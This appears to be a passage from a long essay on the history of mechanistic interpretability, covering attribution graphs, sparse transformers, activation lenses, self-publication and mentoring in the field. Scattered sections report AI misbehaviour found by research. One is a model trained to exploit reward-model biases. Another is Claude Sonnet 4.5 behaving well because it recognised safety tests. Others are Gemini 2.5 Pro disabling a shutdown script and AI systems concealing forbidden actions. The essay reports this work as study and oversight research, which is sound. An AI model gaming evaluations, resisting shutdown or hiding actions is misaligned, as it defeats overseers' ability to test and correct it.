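| "Dallas" feature, directly | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6 |

If the threshold is 4, the "Austin" feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature, the total falls to 3 and the "Austin" feature switches off. If "Texas" depends entirely on "Dallas", removing "Dallas" takes away both its own 0.5 and the 3 from "Texas", leaving 2.5, while "say a capital" is unaffected. The 0.5 from the error node is a part of the computation that nobody can interpret.

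The real graphs are far larger. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the total number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers label the features by reading passages that activate them, then combine similar features by hand into groups such as "Texas".

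In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. The "Texas" and say-a-capital features both promoted "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues then tested the explanation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

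In the most convincing test, the researchers repeated the analysis with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer. They could also insert places that aren't US states, but sometimes had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer.

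Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as their most important evidence. Their method of intervening guaranteed that some of the changes they measured in other features would match the graph.

### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from impression rather than formal measurement, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. At that rate, understanding the roughly 250 successes among 1,000 prompts would take 250 to 500 hours.

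Some of the successes were surprising. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise its way to a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" plan, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some of the plans.

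Another example resembled the Clarity team's auditing game. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases of the automated judges that score models during training, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues expected the features for these biases to be active only when a bias was relevant, but found them active in every conversation, apparently because training had tied them to the model's role as an assistant.

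Other researchers soon adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, describes a joint effort by people at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind to replicate and extend it.

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. Because it copies the attention shares from the original model, the graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended there. For an induction head, this would leave out the matching step, which is most of what makes the mechanism interesting. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when their small model was completing an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and correctly added "DAG" after the opening "N". The graph had clear paths from the last three words, but "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect it mainly affected where the heads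 attended.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies a subtler problem. Suppose a model goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" in one layer and from "Texas" to "Austin" in a later one. A faithful transcoder needs an active feature for each step. But a single "Dallas" feature can produce the same outputs alone by writing to both layers. Training penalizes active features, so it favours the single feature. The graph would then lead straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" even though the model went through "Texas".

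The paper demonstrates this in a small logical network whose true circuit was known. Its evidence from real language models is only preliminary. In those models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders limited to one layer sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Because the bias tends to hide intermediate steps, it casts little doubt on the "Texas" step, which the Sacramento swap also supports, but it makes the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" harder to trust.

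These gaps matter a great deal for auditing. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance they had missed a problem. They expected better methods to replace the cross-layer transcoder.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain a model after training has made it complicated. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train simpler models. They trained small transformers in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

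One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could without harming its performance on this task. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe completely. An early layer has one neuron that becomes active at either kind of quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

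To use invented numbers, an opening double quotation mark might set the two neurons to 1 and +1, an opening single mark might set them to 1 and −1, and every other token might set both to 0. The head attends to the position where the first value is 1 and moves the second value to the end of the text. There, +1 favours a double mark and −1 favours a single one. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does. The task did not require the rest of the network, and the network failed at it when the researchers removed the circuit.

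At a similar overall loss, the circuits in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers couldn't keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also used simple tasks that they chose by hand.

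This method is too expensive for building a leading commercial model, so the researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain it. The results were preliminary. For now, the work mainly shows that a trained language model can contain circuits that people understand from beginning to end.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's first circuits paper, had become less optimistic by September 2025, when he told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead work on whatever problems seemed most important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, using any method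 that helped.

Their main example came from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are (3, 1) for a prompt that describes a test and (1, 1) for a matching prompt that describes ordinary use. The difference between them is (2, 0), and subtracting that from activations of (4, 5) gives (2, 5). This method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research.

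Nanda and colleagues chose this result because it was useful and required very little understanding. But they also mention that several other directions stopped the model from saying it was in a test without bringing back the bad behaviour. It is hard to say which direction gives the true rate of bad behaviour without knowing what each one changes inside the model.

Nanda and colleagues thought the field had mostly measured its progress badly. Their own team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, without knowing how much accuracy was needed. They say they learned much more from practical tests, such as comparing autoencoders with simple classifiers. They had expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

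They now want every project to have a "proxy task", a measurable problem in current models that resembles the future problem they care about. The task can still be about understanding, so the Clarity team's auditing game would qualify.

They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

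Nanda and colleagues listed several obstacles to explaining a model completely. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors. When researchers removed one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining one prediction covers very little of what they do. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough for leading developers to use.

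Part of their argument was that AGI might arrive within two to five years, so they wanted to prioritize research that would help by then. But they said they would still want regular practical tests if it were 20 years away. They considered ambitious work one bet among several and did not claim it was useless or should stop, but they thought an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

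### The case for full understanding

A few days later, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious programme was still making progress. Researchers were finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously, most recently in the sparse transformers. Gao, who was giving a personal view rather than OpenAI's, thought that knowing a model's mechanisms would make it much easier to work out why it misbehaved.

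The Sonnet 4.5 example supports this point, and so does the weakness that Lindsey and colleagues admitted in their method. Partial understanding can be enough to find a problem, but concluding that a model has no hidden problem requires some assurance that nothing important was overlooked. A method that works on a quarter of prompts can't provide that assurance.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection: studying a model's insides takes more effort than studying its outputs, but the pragmatic approach makes both compete on the same practical tasks. Research that improves understanding without outperforming other methods on those tasks will tend to disappear, even if it would have led to something better later. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they aim to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. The Clarity team spent months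 on the curve detectors and would have struggled to justify that work by this standard.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, arguing that scientists can rarely say in advance how their most important discoveries will be useful. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin couldn't have planned their work around its effects within ten years. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Famous examples can't settle this, because people remember the open-ended research that succeeded and forget most of the rest.

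Another commenter, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the ambitious programme's dominance on a culture of genius worship around Olah and said the programme's failure was foreseeable. The commenter gave little evidence for the claim about Olah. But DeepMind's account of its own work on sparse autoencoders supports the more modest criticism that researchers invested heavily in a method before testing whether it was useful.

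It is also unclear what complete understanding would mean. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. A more reasonable goal is for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. This is closer to how programmers understand a large piece of software.

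*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is missing something. It agrees with the pragmatists that researchers need to work from real behaviour and data, but proposes training a separate system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The predictions would be easy to score, but people would have to decide how far to trust the second system.

### Reading activations as words

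In 2026 Anthropic introduced two tools that translate a model's activations into words without tracing a circuit. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add to the residual stream. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed table for each layer. Applying a layer's table to its activations from a new prompt produces a list of words that represent the concepts at that layer.

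Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain how the average can be misleading. Suppose that at three positions, raising one number in the stream by 1 changes the score for "Texas" by 2, 2 and −10. The average is −2, so one unusual position would make the lens wrongly treat that number as evidence against "Texas". Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups of similar ones and computes a table for each group. It then learns how much weight to give each table, and mostly discards those that produce poor results. If it discarded the table for the group containing the third position, the average would be 2.

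In their tests, the J++ lens was better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might show "Texas" in the middle of the network. It wouldn't show what put "Texas" there or whether the answer depended on it. Researchers would still need an experiment like the Sacramento swap to find out.

Anthropic's other tool, the natural language autoencoder, came out in May 2026. It represents activations as a written description instead of a list of features, so people don't have to label millions of features. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a statement in the description back to a particular part of the activations, and that the system may invent thoughts the model never had. Checking whether the activations can be rebuilt from the text only tests the description as a whole, so a false sentence could still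 go unnoticed among accurate ones.

### Anthropic's new priorities

The autumn's findings on neurons strengthened the case for complete reverse engineering. If most neurons in a language model have one main function, as Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argue, researchers may not need a substitute network at all. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their method could use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Because neurons are part of the original model, this would avoid the need for error nodes to correct an imperfect substitute, removing one of DeepMind's main objections. It would still be just as hard to explain attention, follow long tasks and keep track of hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

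Anthropic nevertheless confirmed on 3 December 2026 that its own focus had moved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than the ten years in DeepMind's statement.

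Lindsey's argument starts with what current models do. Companies look for problems partly by reading a model's written reasoning, as DeepMind did in the shutdown experiment. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, developers have a greater need for methods that examine activations directly. Reading the written reasoning first, as DeepMind advises, is still sensible, but it will resolve fewer cases.

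AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Anthropic wanted to find out why, which often required knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted. A partial answer soon after an incident helps investigators more than a complete one years later, so the case for nearer-term work is strong even if full understanding is possible.

The team is keeping some basic research, including work on how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations. It also wants to describe models at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest parts. Olah proposed something similar in 2021 to cope with large models.

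## What form of publication replaced Distill?

Five months after Distill stopped, Anthropic's interpretability team opened its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It looks much like Distill, but Anthropic decides what appears on it. Most outside criticism comes after publication, through forum posts, replications and public demos.

### A website in Distill's style

On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team says it would previously have submitted such work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, the team followed David Ha's example of building websites for research projects.

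RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, dates the first posts, exercises and a set of videos, to 17 December 2021. The paper on small attention-only models followed on 22 December, along with a note on Garcon, the team's software for examining large models. A day later the team released PySvelte, a tool for connecting Python code to interactive diagrams.

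In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team asked viewers to treat the recordings like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warned that errors were "very possible". The videos described the sudden change early in training almost three months before the paper on it came out. Before the paper's release, a post titled *Transformer Circuits* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recommended the whole playlist. Its author found it hard to believe that, after the change, large models gained no more from context than small ones. This oddity also limits the paper's measure of in-context learning.

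The site's longer papers kept a lot from Distill. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, lets readers browse the features from 90 training runs or see every feature active on each word of 25 texts. Its contribution statement records who drew the diagrams and who ran the experiments that didn't work out. It also has a section of outside comments and replications, which the researchers modelled on Distill.

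Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, wrote the replication. He trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that the main results held. But more than half of his features were almost never active, and nearly all of these had learned to detect the same thing, which he couldn't identify. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Publishing his findings was an improvement on Distill's Circuits articles, which had mostly thanked their critics without printing what they said.

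Anthropic dropped Distill's open submissions and independent editors. Bricken and colleagues invited comments from people they had already discussed their results with. When the Thread opened, the team hoped it might also host collaborations with other institutions. By February 2026, its home page was headed "Anthropic's Interpretability Research", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The Thread is therefore not the neutral venue that Distill's editors had hoped standalone websites would be.

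### Notes for a lab meeting

In May 2023 the team began publishing collections of short notes called Circuits Updates. By July 2026 these collections made up 19 of the 54 items in the feed, not counting the link to the original Distill series. In the first, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team asked readers to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Olah, Joshua Batson and Shan Carter edited the collection, and Olah and Batson also wrote several of the notes.

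The format let the researchers admit things that would look odd in a finished paper. In one note, they said that they didn't really know what a "feature" was, although their whole research programme depended on the idea. They suggested that the true features are the ones that give the shortest description of a layer's activations for a given accuracy, a definition that might also settle how many features a model has. The description has to record the direction of each feature and how active it is on every example. A longer list of features takes more information to write down, but fewer features may be active on each example.

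This worked on artificial data, where they knew the right number of features in advance. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported no compelling sign that it worked on real data. Anyone considering the same idea could learn that the team had tried it and had not yet succeeded.

The first update also discussed a long list of work by other groups and collected new comments on older papers, which people who had already read those papers would probably have missed.

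### What others did with one note

The crosscoder shows how a preliminary note could develop. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it on 25 October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, warning that the work was less rigorous than their full papers. One of its uses was "model diffing", or studying what has changed between two versions of a model, much as programmers review changes to software. Lindsey and colleagues credit the Clarity team with first describing this problem, in 2018.

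A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from several layers or several models at once. To compare models A and B, researchers run the same text through both. Each learned feature i has a single activation fᵢ but two directions, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, one for each model. If Aᵢ is close to zero and Bᵢ is long, the feature seems to belong only to model B. Training minimizes

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖ + ‖Bᵢ‖)

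where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations, x̂_A and x̂_B are the crosscoder's copies of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 seemed specific to each model, and the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of those.

Two days later, Kissane and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which used two small Gemma models from Google and included code and a notebook. They found the same three groups of features (shared, base-only and chat-only), but they counted about 225 chat-only features and 60 base-only ones, while Anthropic had found roughly equal numbers of each. They couldn't explain the difference, partly because they didn't know what data Anthropic had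 used.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (February 2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues cited the replication as one reason to think that the equal numbers in Anthropic's result came from its own models or training setup rather than from the method. They also found a likely reason why features belonging to one model were so hard to interpret. A shared feature reduces errors in both models, so a feature that helps only one must represent more things to be worth including. Reserving a set of features for both models to share made the rest easier to interpret.

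Two months later, outside researchers identified a more basic fault. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that the penalty in the formula can make a concept look new to the fine-tuned model when both models have it. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, with an activation of 1 and λ = 0.6. For a strength s, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimizes

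(s − d)² + 0.6d

which is d = s − 0.3. The concept's direction gets a length of 1.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so fine-tuning appears to have created it. The researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of data, and this greatly reduced the problem.

Reviewers might have caught the fault before publication, but they seldom retrain a paper's networks. Later researchers could use both repairs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) combined BatchTopK with reserved shared features to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through training.

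Checking a note can also take little time and computing power. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated another of Anthropic's preliminary methods on a tiny language model, with some changes. The training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

### Forums, social media and feature browsers

Anthropic's site was one part of a mostly informal literature. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that until mid-2023, researchers who called their work mechanistic interpretability mostly shared it on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publishing such work because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

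Sparse autoencoders for language models developed largely this way. After Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer and wrote an interim report. Others partly replicated the results, extended the method to a six-layer model and posted their own reports. This work led to a conference paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues, who had been exploring several methods in parallel, wrote that Sharkey's group deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders.

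Researchers also used forum posts and social media to explain formal papers. Neel Nanda's post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* presented a Google DeepMind paper on behalf of its authors and linked to summaries on Twitter. Nanda added his own opinion that work on small models was still worthwhile because experiments on them were much faster. Such opinions help readers decide what to work on, but a casual reader can easily mistake them for findings of the paper.

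Feature browsers let readers check a claim. Bricken and colleagues made a page for each feature showing the passages that activate it most strongly, and these pages became a standard format. Other researchers wrote open software for making such pages, and Kissane and colleagues used it for their crosscoder. Neuronpedia is a public site that hosts similar pages for many models. In 2026, it announced collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as circuit-tracing tools that include attention. Neuronpedia is closer than Anthropic's own site to the shared venue that Distill's editors wanted.

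Goodfire's interactive essays of 2026 are closer to Distill's articles. Cammarata called his an "informal research essay and working hypothesis". It takes about 65 minutes to read and links to a browsable copy of his retrained InceptionV1. Readers could examine the image model's neurons themselves, but they had to take more of the claims about language models on trust, because he left some of the evidence on the largest ones for a companion paper. His 90% estimate led to a public argument even though he had labelled the essay a working hypothesis.

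### Review after publication

In July 2026 Anthropic asked a researcher who works on Google's Gemini models to write a public review of its paper on the J-lens. Such a review is much more independent than comments from colleagues, although Anthropic still chose the reviewer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer reported reproducing the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer accepted that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but doubted some of the finer details and expected the J-lens to produce many false positives.

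The review also tested a simpler explanation for one of the paper's results. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then find its capital. The simpler explanation is that it combines a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city in one step. If so, replacing "France" inside the model should change the answer about as often as replacing "Paris". In Anthropic's experiments, replacing the country in the middle layers changed the answer much more often than replacing the capital, which supports the two-step account. The two replacements were about equally effective on some of the prompts the reviewer tried with Qwen, but the reviewer still favoured the two-step account overall.

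*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, an older tool that applies a model's final output weights directly to earlier layers. The test used only 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in Anthropic's paper, but the amount of text may not explain the failure. Increasing the number to 150 barely changed the results, and the reviewer had found that even ten short prompts seemed to be enough. The J-lens may also be poorly suited to GPT-2, which is much older and smaller than Qwen.

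Others improved the tool. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changed how the calculation passes backward through the network, which made the results clearer in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built this change into the J++ lens in October. Their note on Anthropic's site is a short summary. The full account is on LessWrong, the code is online, and Neuronpedia has a demo.

Outsiders are less able to check what Anthropic reports about Claude. They can test the J-lens on Qwen or a crosscoder on Gemma, but they can't repeat an experiment that needs Claude's weights. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a known mechanism, which can show whether the method works there but not whether a particular graph of Claude is right. Peer reviewers would have the same limit unless Anthropic gave them access.

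Anthropic also decides which results to publish, and readers cannot know what it has left out. It has published some unflattering results, including reports of many crosscoder features that nobody could interpret.

### The case for self-publication

Distill's editors had recommended self-publication in 2021 partly because it is fast. It also lets authors use whatever format suits their work, without having to fit it to an existing journal. The editors pointed out that in many areas of physics, posting papers online without waiting for a journal was already the main way to publish. The crosscoder work supports the argument about speed, since six months was enough for a replication, a revised interpretation and the correction of a serious fault.

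Good articles take a lot of work even when they are self-published. *Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors. Four of them made its diagrams, and two replaced an earlier interface for exploring features with a new one. Few university groups could spare that many people. The Circuits Updates are a sensible compromise because researchers can publish a small result without building an interface for it.

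No one outside has to approve the references either, so credit to earlier work depends on how well the authors know it. The crosscoder note includes a long and careful history of attempts to compare networks. The May 2023 update was less thorough about activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. It directed readers to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had used the method on neural networks in 2020, which a reviewer from language research might well have noticed.

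Distill's editors acknowledged that journals can push research groups to engage with each other's criticism. Anthropic voluntarily responded to Kissane and colleagues and adopted the R-lens improvement. If the team ignores a critic, the critic can post a rebuttal on LessWrong, but no independent editor can ask the team to reply.

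## How did newcomers learn to do this research?

Articles, notes and code let outsiders check a result, but they seldom show how a researcher chose the question or noticed that an early answer was wrong. Newcomers learned these skills mostly from people already doing the research, and from their guides, recordings and software. The best-documented case is Neel Nanda, who worked under Olah at Anthropic and later mentored about 50 others.

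### Taste and technique

Olah divides research skill into taste, the ability to choose good problems and good ways to attack them, and technique, the ability to carry out the work. In machine learning, technique includes training models, programming and even using a code editor well. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recommended learning these skills by pair programming, in which two people write code together, because many of them are hard to pass on any other way.

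Taste is harder to learn because it usually takes months to find out whether an idea was good. Olah's rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) suggests ways to get quicker but less reliable feedback. He thought the most useful exercise was to write down a list of research ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. The ratings are only guesses, but a mentor can rate 30 ideas in an afternoon, and someone who finishes three projects a year would take ten years to test that many.

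Olah also suggested asking colleagues how they choose their problems and, when somebody else publishes an idea you had, comparing the result with what you expected. He advised taking a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which you would choose if you were starting from scratch, so that you don't get stuck on one direction.

He compared choosing a problem to investing. A researcher can work on something everyone agrees is important, which may produce a result a few weeks sooner, or try to "beat the market" by finding something other people undervalue, as he tried to do with interpretability.

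None of this replaces doing research. Olah warned against looking for the perfect problem before starting work, and thought taste depended on "research intimacy", or close familiarity with the material. The Clarity team gained this familiarity by looking at many examples, which Olah preferred to do before deciding what to search for. This is a good habit, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. The group looked closely at the neuron for cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it.

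### From Olah's team to independent work

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020. He had an offer from a trading firm but instead spent a year on three internships in AI safety, one of them with Daniel Filan, who had commented on drafts of the Circuits articles. He didn't enjoy any of the internships very much. He later told 80,000 Hours that Olah's work on image models, including the curve detectors, attracted him to interpretability. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team.

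In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said he had greatly underestimated the value of having Olah as a mentor. While helping to write the team's first paper on language models, he named the three ways an earlier attention head can affect a later one. Olah's praise made him feel he had contributed something real, and he became less insecure.

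But Nanda wasn't sure that he wanted to continue until he had left Anthropic and led his own project. He chose a puzzle called grokking, in which a small model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. His model added numbers modulo 113, so sums wrapped around to 0 after 112. He studied its weights and found that it treated the numbers as rotations around a circle.

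A clock does the same thing with 12 numbers. On a clock, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. This is the right answer, because 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 more than 12. The model represented each rotation by its sine and cosine, and combined two rotations using identities such as

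cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Each input had only 113 possible values, so the model could memorize the sines and cosines it needed without learning a general way to compute them.

Once Nanda knew the mechanism, he could watch it form during training. The mechanism developed gradually while the model still relied on memorized answers, and performance on new examples jumped only when the model got rid of those answers. His approach resembled the Clarity team's work on curve detectors, but he had found the problem himself.

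### Recordings, guides and TransformerLens

The paper on language-model circuits was hard to read. One evening Nanda recorded himself talking through it for three hours, using his laptop's built-in microphone and drawing diagrams on the trackpad. Several people told him the paper made no sense to them until they heard the recording. He got the idea from Cammarata, who had recorded himself reading *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and playing with its interactive diagrams.

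This recording took far less work to make than a Distill article. By the reasoning in *Research Debt*, the three hours spent recording it come to about two seconds for each of its roughly 5,000 views, although anyone who watches it all also spends three hours. Nanda also posted recordings of himself doing research, which can show things a paper leaves out, such as how he decides what to plot next.

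In *About Me*, Nanda lists a searchable glossary of the field's jargon among his teaching materials. The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, his software library, directs beginners to his guide to getting started and to a series called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". The series was especially useful for people who couldn't yet judge which problems were worth working on, because they could rely on Nanda's judgment.

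At Anthropic, Nanda used Garcon, an internal tool that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described, to examine large models. After he left, he was frustrated to find plenty of public software for running and training models but very little for studying their insides, so he created TransformerLens. The library lets people record a model's activations and change them while the model runs. A beginner can use it to look for induction heads in GPT-2, for example.

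TransformerLens works with small models in a web browser, so people can start without a job at an AI company. Nanda credits Elhage and Olah with building Garcon and showing him how much good tools speed up exploration. He no longer maintains the library. Joseph Bloom, whom he had mentored, maintained it for a time, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson are now listed as its maintainers.

### An hour and a half a week

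In early 2023, Nanda was about to join DeepMind. He expected to work there as an individual researcher, but the team's leader stepped down a few months later and Nanda gradually took over. He did most of his mentoring in his spare time through MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. At one point in 2023 he had nine mentees.

One of the early projects tested the Clarity team's claim of universality. Bilal Chughtai, working with Nanda and Lawrence Chan, trained small networks on several mathematical operations related to modular addition. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different mechanisms, though all from the same limited set. The result counts against the strongest version of universality, at least for tiny networks. Other researchers later disputed the paper's account of the mechanism, and Nanda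 said in the 2023 interview that he and his co-authors might have been wrong.

By 2025 he had a much more elaborate way of choosing people. His call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, investigating a problem of their choice and writing up what they learned. About 32 would then spend five weeks online, ending with a two-week project in pairs. About eight would go on to a 12-week program in person, in which each pair would write a paper.

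Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so supervising eight people takes six hours. He told 80,000 Hours that he can't write their code and often doesn't read it. Instead, he helps them choose experiments, looks for flaws in their results and tells them when to give up on an idea. A short meeting can help a newcomer a lot because these skills take years to learn but very little time to use.

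How newcomers entered the field had also changed. In 2021 Olah advised them to write to a researcher whose work they knew well, and said he had spent a week on some of his own emails. By 2025 Nanda was telling people who asked him for mentorship to apply to MATS. An unsigned analysis of the program's admissions, MATS (2026), puts the number of applicants for the summer 2026 group at about 2,200. About 120 received offers, or one in 18.

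According to Nanda's 2025 figures, he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Arthur Conmy runs the applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind, under Nanda. Josh Engels left a PhD early to join Nanda's group and co-wrote its statement on pragmatic interpretability. Bloom is head of model transparency at the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

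### Short projects and exciting results

In 2025 Nanda advised beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics, including linear algebra and writing a small transformer from scratch. They should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they could try something more ambitious, but in stretches of one or two weeks. After each stretch they should move on to something else unless the project was going very well.

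He told newcomers not to worry about research taste at first. They can find out within minutes whether their code works and within days whether an experiment was well designed, so they learn those skills sooner than taste. Until they develop taste, they can get a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper.

In *My research process*, Nanda defines taste more broadly than Olah does, as the judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as whether an odd result deserves attention. His method for acquiring it is close to Olah's, which he credits as the inspiration. He advises students to predict a mentor's answer before asking a question and, if they are wrong, to paraphrase the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees they have understood it.

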